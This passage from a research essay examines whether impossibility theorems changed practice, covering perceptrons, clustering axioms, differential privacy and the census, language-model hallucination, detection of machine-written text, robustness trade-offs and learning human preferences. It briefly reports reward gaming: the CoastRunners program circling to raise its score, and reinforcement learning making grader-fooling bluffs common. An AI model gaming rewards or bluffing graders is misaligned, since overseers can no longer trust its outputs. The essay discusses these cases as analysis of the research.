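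Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this the "official interpretation" and attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own way of distributing money and authority, and its researchers needed to justify their approach. Olazaran found that people within the research area could read the results in quite different ways. The official history changed when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

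The official history changed although the theorem was the same in 1989 as in 1969, which is good evidence for this account. The dispute over perceptrons also began in the late 1950s and early 1960s, years before the book. But we can't tell from either fact how much money neural networks would have received if Minsky and Papert had never published. A funding agency with a limited budget may have considered the proof a good reason to back something else, even though Minsky and Papert worked on the rival approach.

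Hardware may have mattered as well. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that early computers saved money by reusing one small processor for everything, while a neural network needs many units working in parallel, which would have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon. This argument rests on engineering rather than historical evidence, but if it is right, a good training method would have achieved little in the 1970s. The recollection that Minsky and Papert's theorems held the field back for over a decade fits all of these explanations equally well.

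Symbolic AI did not help researchers build a better perceptron. It was a separate programme with its own goals, and it happened to be ready to take the money and the students. Unless a rival programme counts as a replacement method, the case does not support the idea that a proof needs one to change practice.

### Clustering

Clustering methods group items using only the distances between them. In 2002 Jon Kleinberg, who later co-wrote the fairness theorem for probability scores, proposed three requirements, or axioms, for any such method.

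- Scale invariance: changing the units, say from kilometres to miles, doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the method's answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

No method satisfies richness, scale invariance and consistency together. If one did, richness would mean there is some map of towns, A, on which the method leaves every town on its own, and another map of the same towns, B, on which it puts them all in one group. We can enlarge map B until every distance on it is greater than the matching distance on map A. Scale invariance means the method still puts all the towns in one group. But the enlarged map is also what you get from map A by moving separate towns further apart, so consistency requires the method to leave every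 town on its own.

Kleinberg proved that a clustering method with scale invariance and consistency can never produce both a grouping and a finer version of it. Ruling out the two extreme groupings, in which all points share one group or each point has its own, doesn't avoid this problem when there are four or more points, because some of the remaining groupings are still finer versions of others.

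A clustering method can satisfy any two of the axioms. Kleinberg's examples use single linkage, which starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. This method violates only richness if it stops at a fixed number of groups, only scale invariance if it stops when the remaining groups are more than a fixed distance apart, and only consistency if that distance is instead a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data.

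Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), attributed Kleinberg's impossibility result to the way he had formalised the problem. Suppose a method finds six groups of towns, and the groups then drift apart until they form three distant pairs. The six groups are still as tight, but three larger groups now describe the map better. Under the consistency axiom, the method cannot switch to them. Ackerman and Ben-David applied the axioms to scores for groupings instead of to methods. In their version, a helpful change in the distances must not make the existing grouping's score worse, but another grouping may now score better.

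The rewritten axioms are compatible. One score that satisfies them is calculated by choosing a central item in each group, dividing every other item's distance from its own centre by its distance from the next nearest centre, and averaging the results. Lower scores are better. Doubling all the distances doesn't change the ratios, and tightening the groups or separating them cannot increase the ratios. The score also satisfies richness, because if every distance within the desired groups is 1 and every other distance is 10, the desired grouping scores 0.1. The three axioms also allow some absurd scores, such as one that doubles whenever two particular items are in different groups, so Ackerman and Ben-David added a fourth axiom to exclude scores that depend on the identity of the items.

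This reply addresses a different question and does not refute Kleinberg's theorem. A program that searches for the grouping with the best score is a clustering method, so it must still violate one of his axioms. It violates consistency, but the example of the six groups suggests that this matters little.

There is little sign that users of clustering noticed either paper. The best evidence is the continued popularity of k-means, a method that divides the data around k centres, with the user choosing k. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) describes algorithms based on k-means as very popular and very successful in practice, yet proves that k-means can break Kleinberg's consistency axiom even on data with clearly separated groups. A 2009 post on a language-processing blog, *Why I don't buy clustering axioms*, shows that some applied researchers did know the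 theorem and were unimpressed.

They then weakened the axiom so that the grouping has to stay the same only if the natural number of groups does. K-means satisfies this version if the largest group is at most one and a half times the size of the smallest and every item is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own. Ackerman and Ben-David had also checked that the best-performing scores in an earlier survey satisfied their axioms. In both papers, the theorists adjusted the axioms so that methods in common use would satisfy them.

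Kleinberg's theorem gave users no reason to switch clustering methods, because it shows that no method can satisfy all three of its axioms. People who choose the number of groups in advance give up the richness axiom, which requires that every possible grouping of the data be attainable, and they have not found this a problem.

### Privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that could not be learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can guarantee this.

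Suppose exact heights are private, and an attacker knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself. But if a database gives women's average heights by nationality, the attacker can work out Gross's height, even if she is not in the database.

The general proof encrypts a secret with information that the database reveals. Users of a useful database learn something they could not have predicted. Suppose this is the string of bits 1011, and somebody's secret is 0110. An informant who knows both strings compares them, writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, and gives the attacker the result, 1101. This looks random to someone without the database, but someone who has learned 1011 from it can reverse the comparison and read the secret. Dwork and Naor extended the argument to answers that are partly predictable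 or noisy, so adding noise to the statistics does not prevent the attack.

They concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived". They also explain that encryption can achieve a very similar goal because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, but with a public database the legitimate user and the attacker may be the same person.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim published a theorem in 2003 showing that if you publish many reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset, an attacker can reconstruct part of it. The privacy researcher Desfontaines calls the result "simple but devastating." Suppose a clinic reports one positive test between Ann and Ben, and two between Ben and Cal. Ben and Cal must both be positive, so Ann must be negative. Real tables cover larger groups, but an attacker with enough overlapping tables can solve for individuals in the same way. To prevent this when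 an attacker sees many counts, the errors in those counts have to be roughly as large as the square root of the number of people, which is on the order of 100 for a dataset of 10,000.

Dwork, in *Differential Privacy* (2006), presented the impossibility of Dalenius's goal together with a new goal. Take two databases, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. A procedure K for releasing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

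Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If an insurer that consults the database would have a 10 per cent chance of turning Gross down without her record in it, including her record can raise that chance to 11.05 per cent at most. For a family of five the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65, so the protection weakens as groups grow. The attacker who knows about Lithuanian women still learns Gross's height, but Gross could not have prevented that by staying out of the database. The new goal relaxes Dalenius's, and ε measures how much protection remains.

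The standard way to reach the goal is to add random noise. For a single count, the noise has an average size of 1/ε, or 10 in this example. An error of 10 hardly matters in a city of 100,000 people, but it makes the count for a street of 12 people useless. The values of ε also add up across releases, so an agency that publishes more tables must add more noise to each or accept weaker protection.

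### Noise in the US census

Federal law requires the US Census Bureau to keep people anonymous in its statistics. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that it used differentially private noise after the 2020 census. By then the definition of differential privacy was well over a decade old, and the Bureau had evidence of the privacy risk from its own data. Johnson and Bowen report in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the Bureau's simulated attacks reconstructed and re-identified records, and that the Bureau considers the standards of the 1980 census insufficient.

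Much of the burden fell on the people who used the data. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method, and a federal court declined to block it. Some demographers argued that the simulated attack did little better than informed guessing, which would weaken the case for adding so much noise. The most persistent objection is that noise distorts the counts of small communities most. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said that small groups are both the hardest to protect and the most hurt by privacy measures.

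On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" from all the Bureau's statistical products. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment. The order, which Desfontaines reproduces in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, lists accurate and objective information as a primary aim and directs the Bureau to prefer coarser categories and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban goes well beyond differential privacy. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders read it as covering data swapping, an older technique, and North Carolina OSBM (2026), a state budget office, dates the Bureau's use of noise to the 1970s.

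The order can't change the theorem, so if the Bureau may not add noise to its counts, it has to publish fewer or broader ones, or accept that attackers can reconstruct more records. Bureau officials confirmed in August that they would stop publishing entire data sets, Talking Points Memo reports. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a guide for data users, says the order has already delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) adds that key figures for drawing electoral districts may disappear. Small places are likely to lose most again, this time because their figures will be missing instead of noisy. Many experts and advocacy groups see a political motive, which the officials deny.

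In machine learning, differential privacy usually works by limiting how much any one training example can change the model and adding noise to each update. This stops the model from memorising individual records in detail, but it also makes learning harder. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained this way from the start. Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A company that competes on how capable its models are has little reason to accept such a loss unless a law or a customer requires it.

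### Comparing the cases

| | Replacement when the proof appeared | Who paid for the change | Demonstrated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | A rival programme, but no well-known way to train deeper networks | Neural network researchers | On simple tasks such as parity |
| Clustering | None | Nobody, since users changed little | None that troubled users |
| Privacy | Differential privacy | Users of detailed statistics | Attacks on real data |

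In research, at least, privacy best supports the view that a proof needs a replacement method to change practice. But the replacement alone did not change deployed practice quickly, and privacy attacks, which began before the proof, probably mattered a great deal. Latanya Sweeney had identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching them with a voter list, and Dwork and Naor credit her "spectacular privacy compromises" with helping to revive computer scientists' interest in the problem. Such attacks have since become a research subject of their own, surveyed in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*.

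Experiments showing that a method fails don't seem to be enough to change practice either, since many people kept using SHAP after it had done badly in them. In disentanglement, by contrast, researchers soon had an alternative, which was to train on pairs of images.

A change in practice also depends on whether the people who decide on it bear the consequences. Agencies and rival laboratories could drop neural networks without losing much. The Census Bureau chose to add noise to its statistics, but outside users had to work with the less accurate figures, and the method's opponents could draw on their complaints. A good replacement can therefore be abandoned for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

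Three cases can't establish a rule, especially when all three theorems are famous. A theorem that everyone ignored would be unlikely to appear in a comparison like this one because it would leave few traces. Privacy had both a replacement method and a serious failure, while clustering had neither, so these two cases can't show which factor matters more. We also can't know how neural network research would have developed in the 1970s without Minsky and Papert's book.

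It is also unclear whether a replacement method makes a proof influential or results from the proof. Dwork writes that the impossibility of Dalenius's goal "suggests a new measure", so the proof helped produce a replacement for the goal it ruled out. If influential proofs often do this, the presence of a replacement alongside each one would not show that the proof needed it to change practice.

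## When is it safe to ignore a worst case?

People who carry on as before after an impossibility theorem often say that it describes a worst case they will never meet, and sometimes they are right. Theorems about false statements by language models, the detection of machine-written text and attacks on image classifiers are useful for checking this defence, because researchers tested the conclusion of each one or proved a reply to it within a few years.

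### Facts that appear only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that does this well must sometimes hallucinate, even if the text contains no errors.

Suppose the text includes 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that none of the others is about the same person. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20 per cent chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

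A calibrated model, in the sense used here, produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. If it only repeated birthdays from its training data, these would make up all of its output but only 80 per cent of real text. It therefore has to produce new birthdays about 20 per cent of the time, and nearly all of them will be wrong, since each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The exact bound subtracts small terms for chance and miscalibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the bound, under which a perfectly calibrated model with these numbers almost certainly has an error rate of at least 18 per cent.

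Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a rate of hallucination, so nobody can dismiss hallucination as a rare worst case. But the theorem applies only to calibrated models, and developers can give up calibration in post-training, when they adjust how the model answers. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

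The theorem also covers only facts that follow no pattern and that the text rarely repeats. Published articles are usually mentioned in several places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references, a notorious kind of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that the 2023 bound becomes empty once the training text is large enough, unless we add an assumption about how likely the various unseen facts are.

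### A truth designed to defeat the models

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved a result that sounds stronger. For any list of models that a computer program could generate, which is broad enough to include every existing language model, the correct answers can be defined so that every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. The proof numbers the models and all possible questions. If the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on, every model gets at least one question wrong. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because the answers it uses lie on the diagonal of a table of models and questions. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the correct answer to each question must differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, so the correct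 answer to question 10 differs from the answers of the first ten models.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, but their proof constructs a ground truth that the models get wrong without showing that our world contains it. The conclusion repeats the mistake from the depot example, where each rule failed in some depot but every depot had a rule that suited it. They do name some real tasks that are too hard for existing models, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. Few people need the full list for n = 100, which no model can finish because it has about 10³⁰ strings.

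Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose half of the questions users ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that gets every question of more than 20 words wrong fails on infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million questions users ask is that long. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) overlooks this when it uses a diagonal argument to call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional".

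Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that enough correct training data can make the error rate as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers to all short questions. This would take an impractical amount of data, since 27 characters can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of length 20. They don't recommend the program, but use it to argue that when real models fail too often, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal argument.

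### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers only what it can find in a fixed database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator. It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful. Xu and colleagues concede that a model makes no errors if it never answers, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources.

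Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, therefore ask why models keep guessing after post-training. They blame the tests. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday then has one chance in 365 of a point, while a model that admits ignorance gets nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a probability p of being right, the expected score is

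p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. At its launch, only three leading models scored above zero. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model that always guesses scores 100 per cent. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis had removed some of the easier questions in between, but that can hardly explain such a large fall.

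However, a more cautious model can also give fewer correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 per cent, and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22 per cent wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Fable is better otherwise.

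Declining often is also different from declining at the right moments. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models took a multiple-choice test on Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, they declined between 0 and 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, the rate rose by only about five percentage points on average. The models differed far more in how often they declined overall than in how much that rate rose when no option was right. In a similar test in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), the instructions allowed eleven models to answer "none", but they still picked a false answer between 12 and 97.5 per cent of the time.

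Longer conversations are harder still. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models on 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the test appeared, hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases, and in more than 30 per cent even when it could search the web. Abstention gets around the theorems, and developers have shown that it can work on short factual questions, but models still can't be relied on to abstain.

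The tests have changed only partly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four of the best-known benchmarks still do not reward abstaining. Kalai and colleagues wanted developers to change the main tests instead of adding separate ones for hallucination. Artificial Analysis has done this with a test of legal work, which now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

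### Detecting machine-written text

Teachers and editors would like software that recognises machine-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on any such detector. They measure its quality by the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This measure, called AUROC, satisfies

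AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if people and the model write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. When TV is 0.1, no detector can score above 0.595, and a score of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. As models get better at imitating people, detection therefore gets harder.

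In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the bound but replied that a detector can look at more text. Suppose a phrase appears in 60 per cent of a model's sentences and 50 per cent of people's, and the sentences are otherwise alike and independent. The best possible detector scores 0.55 on one sentence, about 0.92 on 100 and more than 0.99 on 400. In general, if the two sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that the result extends to samples that are not independent.

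This works well for someone checking an account that has posted thousands of reviews, but helps much less with a single short essay. A writer can also make detection harder by having another model rephrase the text. If rephrasing halves the difference in each sentence, the detector needs about four times as many sentences. Sadasivan and colleagues allow one important exception, a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer builds into the model's choice of words. A watermark can make TV large again, but only for models whose developers add one.

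Neither theorem settles how well detectors work on the models of 2026. That depends on how much those models' prose still differs from people's and how many users disguise it, both of which researchers have to measure again whenever the models change. Whether a detector works well enough also depends on what it is used for. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts may be fine for estimating how much of a website is machine-written, but a university that uses it on 1,000 honest essays will accuse about ten innocent students.

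### Accuracy against robustness

An image classifier can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. A classifier that withstands such changes is called robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple setting in which no classifier can be both robust and as accurate as possible.

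Suppose a classifier must label each case positive or negative. One strong feature is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the true label 95 per cent of the time. A hundred weak features each average +0.3 for positive cases and −0.3 for negative ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak feature gives little information on its own, but their average has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can turn an average of +0.3 into −0.3, so a classifier that relies on the weak features is almost always wrong under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

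No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, most positive cases have a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. In ordinary data, this pattern nearly always comes from a negative case whose strong feature is misleading, so a highly accurate classifier has to label such cases negative.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such altered cases are not proper adversarial examples. The objection seems fair, because even someone who knew exactly how the data arose would give them the other label. With real pictures, by contrast, a person can still see that an altered picture of a cat shows a cat.

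In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues checked whether common image datasets have the structure that makes accuracy and robustness conflict, and found that pictures from different classes are well separated. Suppose pictures from different classes are always at least 0.2 apart on some scale, and an attacker can move a picture by only 0.03. A classifier can then give each picture's label to everything within 0.03 of it without assigning two labels to the same point. A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists for these pictures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic", though they acknowledge that very similar pictures from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets.

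Their result doesn't show how to train such a classifier, and the trade-off persisted in trained networks. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that several studies, including a comparison of 18 image classifiers, found a significant trade-off. Training for robustness could also reduce accuracy much more for some groups of data than for others. People who used these networks in 2022 therefore still had to choose between accuracy and robustness, even though the theorem's example did not describe their data. Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect that better training could shrink the trade-off, but not evidence that it has.

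### Failures that somebody looks for

The guarantee that Suzuki and colleagues proved holds only if users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. An ordinary user can usually ignore a failure that occurs once in a million questions, but someone who wants the model to fail can have a program try millions of questions, find one that causes a failure and use it every time. The average error rate then matters little. It also matters little when a student rewrites an essay until the detector passes it, or when someone alters a picture to fool a classifier. Nobody picks real learning problems to defeat learners, however, so the simplicity argument against the no-free-lunch theorems is fairly safe.

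Training can find a worst case even when no person is looking for one. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many responses and makes those that score well more likely. If a grader accepts one bluff in 10,000, training can make that kind of bluff common. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes this danger for models trained on benchmark questions with no reward for abstaining.

Even where nobody is searching for the worst case, some users need more than a good average. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4 per cent. A model that is usually right is good enough for help with a crossword, and an institution may likewise accept approximate fairness. But a company that lets a model make payments unsupervised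 needs one that is right almost every time.

How reliable a model must be depends on how much harm its failures cause. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting invented cases. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, and that one penalty exceeded $110,000. More lawyers were probably using the tools, so the rise doesn't show that models got worse. Even a fairly unreliable model is usable here because a lawyer can look up every citation before filing.

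Xu and colleagues say that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as human control. Their theorem is weak support for this, because it applies just as much to harmless uses. A better reason is that very low error rates are hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million random trials without a failure. Even then, the result does not hold if someone deliberately chooses cases that make the model fail.

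## Safety research: negative results on learning what people want

A system that never gets a fact wrong can still do harm if it pursues the wrong goal. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the score that a program learns to raise. A formula for the reward is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For other tasks, the formula is often wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained on the game's score never finished the course, because it could score more by going in circles, crashing as it went.

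Nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer. But as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at defining it. Developers therefore let systems infer what people want from their actions or from which of two answers they prefer. Some theorems limit what a system can learn about one person's goals, and others limit how it can combine the preferences of many people.

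### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then equally good. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb, and the chosen reward may not be the true one.

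Some wrong rewards are more dangerous than a reward of zero because they look sensible. Suppose a walker wants only to reach a summit, which is worth 10. Another possible reward gives 6 for setting out towards a hut on the way, subtracts 6 for leaving the hut, and gives 10 for the summit. Every route to the summit earns 10 in total under both rewards, so we can't tell from the walker's behaviour which one is right. Then a landslide diverts the path so that anyone who sets out for the hut ends up back at the start. A robot that has learned the reward with the hut will set out again and again, collecting 6 each time.

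Economists who infer preferences from choices had described this ambiguity by the early 1990s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine learning researchers deal with it. One approach is to supply more information. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, proved that if people choose somewhat randomly, their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Another approach is to assume that one action in each situation has a known reward. A study of serialised fiction assumed that readers who stop get zero reward, which was enough to separate their enjoyment of the current chapter from their hopes for later ones. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though they fit the observed behaviour perfectly.

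In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) instead relaxed the requirement that the data identify a single reward. They worked out which rewards are consistent with each kind of data, and which uses of a reward this ambiguity would undermine. If the same actions are best under all of these rewards, it doesn't matter which one the system learns. Most kinds of data are good enough for a system that will act in the environment it learned from.

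Comparisons by a rater who never makes mistakes are an exception. Such a rater may always prefer sun to cloud and cloud to rain, but these choices don't show whether they would take certain cloud over an even chance of sun or rain. A rater who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about how strong their preferences are, because mistakes are more common between nearly equal options. This works only if the mistakes follow the pattern that the system assumes.

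The guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards depend on an action's outcome, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever actions now have different effects. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of simulated four-legged "ants". An ant trained to imitate behaviour then failed completely, while one trained by a method designed to recover a reward that carries over to new conditions learned to crawl.

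The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Route recommendation can work despite the ambiguity in the inferred preferences because the recommended routes use much the same roads as the recorded trips.

### Wanting A, or wanting B and choosing badly

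All of this assumes that people pursue their goals well, or make errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. If someone picks A over B, at least three descriptions fit.

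| Description | Value of A | Value of B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher value |
| Perfectly mistaken | 0 | 1 | Pick the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Pick A whatever the values |

If a person chooses A over B, an assistant should bring them A if they are rational and B if they always choose what they value less. Watching more choices doesn't show which is true, because reversing both the person's values and their planner (how they turn values into choices) always predicts the same choices. More generally, any set of values, or reward function, fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. So whatever the assistant does, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

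A preference for simple explanations helps against the no-free-lunch theorem in supervised learning, but it doesn't help in learning what people want. A rational person and a perfectly mistaken person with the opposite values behave identically, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. "Pick the lower value" is as short an instruction as "pick the higher value", and reversing the sign of every value adds almost nothing to a description. The same problem arose with rotated factors in unlabelled pictures.

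Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a preference for simplicity favours silly descriptions over realistic ones. One silly description gives people a reward of 1 for whatever they do. It requires little more than a record of their behaviour, which any complete description has to contain. A realistic description must also specify the size of every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a plausible conjecture. The proved part depends on a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived language can make any description short.

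Nobody believes that people are perfectly mistaken, but ruling it out requires an assumption beyond the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions", and they think people must share some of them, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Real cases are harder to judge than the example in the table. Observers disagree, for instance, about whether a smoker wants to smoke or wants to have quit.

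When people say what they want, that is also behaviour, and taking them at their word is another assumption, though a better one than most.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

The most common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. This rules out a person who always chooses wrongly, but it treats errors as random, so systematic errors look like preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated short-sighted people who overlook a distant reward in favor of a near one. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. In these simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the system's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did.

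A system can also misjudge which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't assess the cheaper product and so buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot then infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot's inferences move strongly towards the opposite of what the person wants, even if the person is sensible.

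Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of human error has to be. They first proved that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They then found a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, if raising the value of something makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this condition,

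expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures the average gap between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and c is a constant that depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the gap halves the bound.

Experiments with simulated biases and with people playing the game Lunar Lander gave similarly encouraging results. This is a careful argument for dismissing a worst case, but Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. They set aside the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had found, because they assumed that the data determine the reward. The bound also doesn't help much if the gap stays large, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible to capture human behaviour fully in a simple model.

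### Did training from human feedback change?

Developers of language models mostly learn preferences by asking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y) so that

probability of preferring y to y′ = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

If two answers' scores differ by one point, raters should prefer the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by two points, 88 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

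This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is a version of noisy rationality. It dates from 1952, and Halpern and colleagues still describe it as widely used in 2026, so there is no sign that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem affected its use. Developers had already made a normative assumption, and they kept using it.

Inferring what people want from raters' choices is reasonable when the raters are good judges. Someone comparing two jokes, for example, is rarely wrong about which they find funnier. The inference is less reasonable for a long legal memo with a persuasive mistake in it. If most raters miss the mistake, the model learns that people want memos like that one.

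Research changed more than deployed practice did. Researchers now study wrong assumptions about people as a problem in its own right, and Skalse and colleagues cite the theorem among the earlier work. The theorem was not the only cause, since Hong and colleagues also give the many biases that behavioural economists have documented as a reason for their work.

### Arrow's theorem and the raters

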